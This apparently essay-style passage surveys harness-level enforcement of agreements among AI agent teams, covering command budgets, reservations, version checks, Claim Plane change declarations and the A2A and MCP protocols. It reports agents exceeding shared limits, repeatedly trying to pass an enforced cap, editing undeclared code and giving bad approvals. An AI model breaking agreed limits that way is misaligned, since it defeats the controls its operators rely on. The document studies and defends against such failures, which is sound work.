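Agents can break an agreement even when it is written down, as the broken promises in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* showed. A record in the context is only one of many things that influence a model's output. But the model only proposes tool calls, and the harness runs them. If the harness holds the record, it can refuse any proposed call that would break the agreement, even when the model hasn't taken the agreement into account.

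### A limit that everyone could see

Heng tested the difference on a task from TeamBench, a benchmark for teams of agents with separate roles. A planner, an executor and a verifier, all running on GPT-6 Sol, could run 20 commands between them. The limit applied to the team's total, and no agent was responsible for it. Each arrangement had five trials:

| Arrangement | Trials over the limit | Median commands run |
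|---|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 | 70 |
| Team shown the live count | 4 of 5 | 29 |
| Harness refuses the 21st command | 0 of 5 | 20 |
| Fixed quotas (executor 14, verifier 6) | 0 of 5 | 20 or fewer |

Seeing the count made the agents more careful, but four of the five teams still exceeded the limit. When the harness enforced the limit, agents tried to exceed it between 1 and 32 times per trial. With enforcement, the average score for partial progress was 0.874, compared with 0.860 for the ordinary teams, so the extra commands achieved almost nothing.

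The useful findings are that the count alone didn't keep teams within the limit and that enforcing the limit didn't harm the work. The software was bound to stop teams at 20 commands because it refuses the 21st. Five trials are too few to estimate how often teams exceed the limit.

### Reserving before spending

Agents can break a shared limit even if each checks its own spending. In Heng's example, two agents share a budget of 10 and each spends 6. Each amount is within the budget, but the total is 12. A shared balance doesn't help if the software checks it first and deducts the money later, because both agents may see 10 before either deduction. A reservation checks the balance and deducts the money in one step, so the second agent sees only 4 left.

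Eberhardt and Habiba (2026), in *From Conversations to Commitments*, apply this to an airline whose agent books rooms for stranded passengers at three competing hotels. The airline's software lets the agent accept an offer only if

money committed + money reserved + maximum cost of the new offer ≤ budget

Suppose the budget is $20,000, the airline has already committed $5,000, and two offers could each cost up to $9,000. The software accepts the first offer, which brings the total to $14,000, but rejects the second, which would bring it to $23,000. The hotel's software similarly sets aside the rooms before it confirms the booking.

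If no confirmation arrives by the deadline, the airline keeps the money reserved, because the hotel may have sent one that is late. It releases the money only when it has the hotel's record that the offer is closed. This prevents the airline from promising the same money twice, but it leaves the money unavailable whenever the connection fails.

Fixed quotas avoid this problem because each agent can check its own share without hearing from the others. In the TeamBench trials, teams with quotas fully completed the task in 4 of 5 trials, compared with 2 of 5 for teams with a shared counter. The shared-counter teams also had to meet a stricter rule for signing off their work, which may explain some or all of the difference. With quotas, however, an agent can't use another's unused share.

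### Checking what an agent read earlier

An agent may read a fact, work for several turns and then act on it after it has changed. Databases have long dealt with this through a method called optimistic concurrency control:

1. The harness records the version number of each item the agent reads.
2. Every change to an item gives it a new version number.
3. When the agent proposes an action, the harness compares the versions it read with the current ones.
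4. If they match, the harness carries out the action in the same step, so that nothing can change in between. If they don't, it refuses, and the agent has to read the items again.

In the beam example, suppose version 3 of the design has a 1 m beam, and the Cost agent prices the steel for it. The Design agent then lengthens the beam to 1.2 m, which creates version 4. The harness refuses an order based on the version 3 price. With language models, recording what the agent read is the hard part, since anything in the context may have influenced the order, including a price quote from five turns earlier.

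Heng tested this on customer-service tasks for a mobile phone carrier, in which the assistant controls the carrier's systems and the customer controls the phone. Heng changed something during the conversation and compared three arrangements. One had no added checks. Another checked each change against the carrier's rules when the agent made the tool call. The full harness also compared versions and monitored whether completed changes stayed in place. The table gives the number of runs with the targeted error, followed by the average score:

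| What Heng did | No added checks | Checks at call time | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made a planned action break the rules | 14 of 34; 0.63 | 0 of 35; 0.86 | 0 of 34; 0.86 |
| Changed a fact the agent had already read | 10 of 10; 0.70 | 10 of 10; 1.00 | 0 of 10; 1.00 |
| Silently undid a completed change | 15 of 15; 0.00 | 14 of 15; 0.07 | 0 of 15; 1.00 |

A check at call time can't catch a change that disappears later, because the change was valid when the agent made it. The full harness detected that the change was gone and sent the agent one notice. The agent redid the work in all 15 runs, although nothing forced it to.

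The middle row also shows a fault that the outcome score doesn't reflect. With checks at call time, the agent acted on an out-of-date figure in every run and still scored 1.00, because the benchmark's grader doesn't test for this error.

Conventional checks did as well as the full harness when Heng's change made an action break the rules. Heng had predicted this, and expects any tool that tracks the relevant information to match the harness. An ordinary program that repeatedly compared the carrier's settings with the intended ones should also catch the silent reversals. In an aircraft design problem, a standard solver matched the harness in all 86 cases with the same amount of work. A developer therefore doesn't need Heng's framework, as long as some part of the system tracks the relevant information.

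The telecom sample is small. The 15 runs with a silent reversal came from three tasks and one model. These runs show that the harness can deal with this problem, but not how often it arises, because Heng caused every reversal deliberately.

### Tests and evidence

Software can also test whether code does what the agents agreed. In the CooperBench pair working on Jinja, the `case_sensitive` option should have been off by default, but Agent 2 turned it on. A short test could group users from "CA" and "ca" without setting the option and check that they form a single group. Agent 2's patch would have produced two groups, and the harness could have rejected it before the merge.

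A rule about format is a weaker test, since software that insists on a time zone will still accept the wrong one.

An agent's claim that it has finished needs evidence about the exact version it submitted. *Claim Plane*, a design for coordinating coding agents, freezes a copy of each agent's code, then tests and merges that copy, so an agent can't test one version and submit another. Eberhardt and Habiba apply the same idea to offers. Each offer has a fingerprint computed from its contents, and an acceptance must cite that fingerprint. If the hotel changes its cancellation terms after the airline has checked the offer, the fingerprint changes and the earlier check no longer counts.

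Such evidence depends on the quality of the test behind it. On another TeamBench task, the harness accepted a verifier's approval only if a visible test passed when the harness reran it. Bad approvals fell from 5 of 5 trials to 2 of 5. But they also fell to 3 of 5 in teams that could see the live state but had no enforcement, so there is little evidence that the rerun helped. Evidence exchanged between companies can also be false, because a company that controls its own software can sign a false statement.

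### Declaring a change before making it

Claim Plane, which Maxim Nikolaev of Vladivostok State University described in July 2026, brings several of these checks together. Before an agent edits any code, it submits a declaration called a ChangeIntent, which lists:

- the exact version of the code it will start from;
- what it will read, write, extend, delete or rename;
- other places it might need to change;
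- what it depends on and what it must leave intact;
- the tests that the finished work should pass;
- when its permission expires.

A model can write the declaration, but fixed rules decide whether the agent may proceed. In general, two agents can safely work at the same time if neither changes anything that the other reads or changes. Claim Plane divides the possibilities more finely:

| What the software finds | What it decides |
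|---|---|
| No relevant overlap | Both agents proceed |
| An overlap that a shared contract allows | Both proceed under the contract |
| One change relies on an interface that the other supplies | The dependent agent works from the stated interface |
| Changes to separate parts of one file | Both proceed, but must stay within their parts |
| One agent relies on something that may change | It proceeds, and the software tracks whether its assumption still holds |
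| Conflicting changes | The agents take turns or split the work differently |
| An ambiguous, inconsistent or circular declaration | The agent must plan again, or the software rejects it |

If an agent changes something a partner relied on, the software marks the partner's work, and any work that builds on it, as out of date until the agents amend their declarations and the software approves them again.

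An agent can rarely predict every edit it will need, so the declaration separates "committed" changes from "contingent" ones. Only committed changes reserve the right to edit, so contingent ones needn't hold up other agents. When an agent first tries to make a contingent change, the software narrows the request to the lines the change needs and reruns the overlap check against all work now in progress, then allows or refuses the edit. The software blocks edits to any place the agent didn't declare.

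These rules hold only if every edit passes through the software. An agent that can write straight to the disk can bypass them.

The July paper reported checking only six CooperBench pairs. *Claim Plane* reported the larger planned trial in August, with 30 pairs attempted three times each under four arrangements, for a total of 360 runs. The benchmark labels half of the pairs as conflicting. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote the declarations, and DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote the code. The strict version of Claim Plane reserved every declared place from the start, while the flexible version let agents' permissions grow as they worked.

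| Arrangement | All pairs that passed | Conflicting pairs | Other pairs | Runs in which agents took turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents at once | 23% | 7% | 40% | 0% |
| Strict Claim Plane | 50% | 60% | 40% | 97% |
| Flexible Claim Plane | 22% | 33% | 11% | 40% |
| Always taking turns | 50% | 60% | 40% | 100% |

The strict version more than doubled the success rate, but only because it made the agents take turns in nearly every run. A simple queue did just as well and, by the study's estimate, was slightly faster (181 seconds against 188) because it needed no declarations.

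The flexible version was better at choosing when agents should take turns, which they did in 67% of runs on conflicting pairs and 13% of the others. However, it stopped 46 of its 90 runs because an agent tried to edit somewhere it hadn't declared. In 45 of these, the agent had declared the right file but the wrong lines, and 15 of those edits were within ten lines of a declared region. Of the 44 runs that it didn't stop, 20 (45%) passed. This is close to the pass rate for taking turns, which suggests that the blocks caused most of the shortfall in its overall pass rate, although the stopped runs may also have been harder.

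The 30 pairs came from only seven tasks in three Python libraries, so the strict version's gain of 27 points over having agents work at the same time is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 10 to 60). The agents also received hints about where to edit, taken from the reference solutions. So far, the evidence supports taking turns when work overlaps, but it doesn't show that Claim Plane can make parallel work both fast and reliable.

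### What the agent protocols carry

Agents built by different companies need a common format for exchanging such records. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in late 2024, and Google published the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025. MCP lets an agent use a tool or data source, while A2A lets one agent delegate work to another (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*).

A2A defines tasks, messages, the finished products of tasks, and an agent card that describes what an agent can do. The agent that delegates a task can follow its status but can't see the other agent's tools, memory or plan. One status means the other agent needs more input, so A2A gives agents a standard way to stop and ask.

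Acceptance is much less clear, because none of the statuses in Google Cloud's *REST Resource* documentation means that an agent has accepted specific terms and promised to meet them. "Submitted" means that the agent has acknowledged the task, and "rejected" means that it has decided, at the start or later, not to do it. If agent B's status is "working", agent A knows only that B has started and hasn't refused so far. "Completed" needn't come with evidence. In Ghumare's sample code, the program that does the work also sets that status.

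A2A has an optional extension for tracing related messages, but *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) points out that it doesn't provide a log that would reveal tampering. Kang and Diponegoro report that IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, which merged into A2A in August 2025, had explicit moves for proposing, accepting and rejecting, but they list no such moves in A2A. Companies can still negotiate in ordinary A2A messages. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes this but acknowledges that the A2A specification doesn't define negotiation.

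MCP can carry precisely structured data, and a tool can require its inputs to follow a set format. But the protocol has had no sessions since July 2026, and each request stands alone. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog, a server that needs to keep information between calls gives the agent a handle to send back later. A hotel's server could use such a handle to identify a room reservation, but MCP doesn't define what the hotel would owe the customer.

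Neither protocol therefore represents a commitment in Singh's sense, which has a debtor, a creditor and a condition. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also finds that A2A cannot pass on consent and authority, and concludes that whoever deploys the agents must add these controls. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that a fact could appear in a message without reaching the right field in either agent's records, because nothing in the protocol reconciled them.

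Several proposals from 2026 fill some of these gaps:

- *Anumati* (2026) adds a record of consent through the extension features that A2A and MCP already have. Its working implementation shows that developers can build this with existing software libraries.
- *VST* (2026) leaves the content of each A2A message unchanged but wraps it in a standard envelope with information about its origin.
- MPAC, which Eberhardt and Habiba describe, requires agents to declare what they intend to do before acting on shared information.
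- CHAP, which they also describe, keeps signed decisions in a log that participants can add to but not rewrite.

Eberhardt and Habiba's own design, Talea, has had only limited testing. A basic version runs in a sandbox, where a restarted agent used the stored conversation to answer a follow-up question. The controls for reservations and authority exist only as specifications. The researchers removed selected controls from a small formal model and saw the failures they expected. This doesn't show that shared records work better than ordinary signed messages with the same controls, but the researchers propose an experiment to test that.

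Their hotel example also shows a limit on sharing. The competing hotels can't see one another's terms, so each hotel's record covers only its own exchange with the airline, and only the airline can combine all three. A shared record may still help an airline agent that joins late or restarts, but it gives the hotels little more than ordinary messages would.

### What enforcement can't fix

İnan and colleagues warned that rigid formats fail when something unexpected happens, and results from the flexible version of Claim Plane support this. Of the 46 runs it stopped, 25 involved pairs with no labelled conflict. The August study proposes a way to amend declarations during the work. The software would work out why the agent needed an unexpected edit, repeat the overlap check, and let the agent continue, wait or plan again. Nobody has yet reported a test of this.

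Changing rules cause a similar problem. Heng simulated 200 purchasing projects in which new approval requirements took effect partway through. When the software kept using the original rules, it accepted 3,961 invalid actions. When it had the new rules but only the original information, it blocked 2,618 valid actions, nearly a quarter of the total. Both errors disappeared when the software reassessed what information it needed after each change. This was possible partly because the simulation was small enough to check every case. In 50 of the projects, the last rule depended on a purchasing freeze that none of the available information revealed, so the software could only report that it couldn't decide.

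Enforcement also covers only what someone has specified correctly. In an early version of the TeamBench experiment, the software counted entries in an internal ledger instead of the commands that the benchmark limited, so it reported no violations when teams ran 22 to 67 commands against a limit of 20. In the price-lookup example, one programmer's new function broke another's rule about clearing old prices, although their edits didn't overlap. Claim Plane might catch this if someone had declared the rule, but the programmer who wrote the function didn't know the rule existed.

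Agents can also agree on something false. In another of Heng's examples, every agent's record shows a budget of $10,000, but an instruction that nobody recorded has cut the budget to $5,000. Every consistency check passes because the records match. Eberhardt and Habiba add that companies with identical records may still disagree about what those records oblige them to do.

Enforcing a mistaken agreement can be worse than having no enforcement. Suppose the orchestrator and the booking agent record an agreement to buy the cheapest flight but leave out the user's 6 PM limit. The harness approves flight 422, which lands at 9:40 PM. If the booking agent then finds the user's original message and tries to buy flight 205, the harness blocks the purchase because it costs more. Without enforcement, the agent could have corrected the mistake.

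Mistakes in an agreement are harder to undo once software enforces it, so by the ask-or-act rule, agents should take more care to confirm the agreement before enforcement starts. They also need a way to change it afterwards. In this case, the harness could send the user the refused request and the agent's reason for it, and the user could then approve flight 205.
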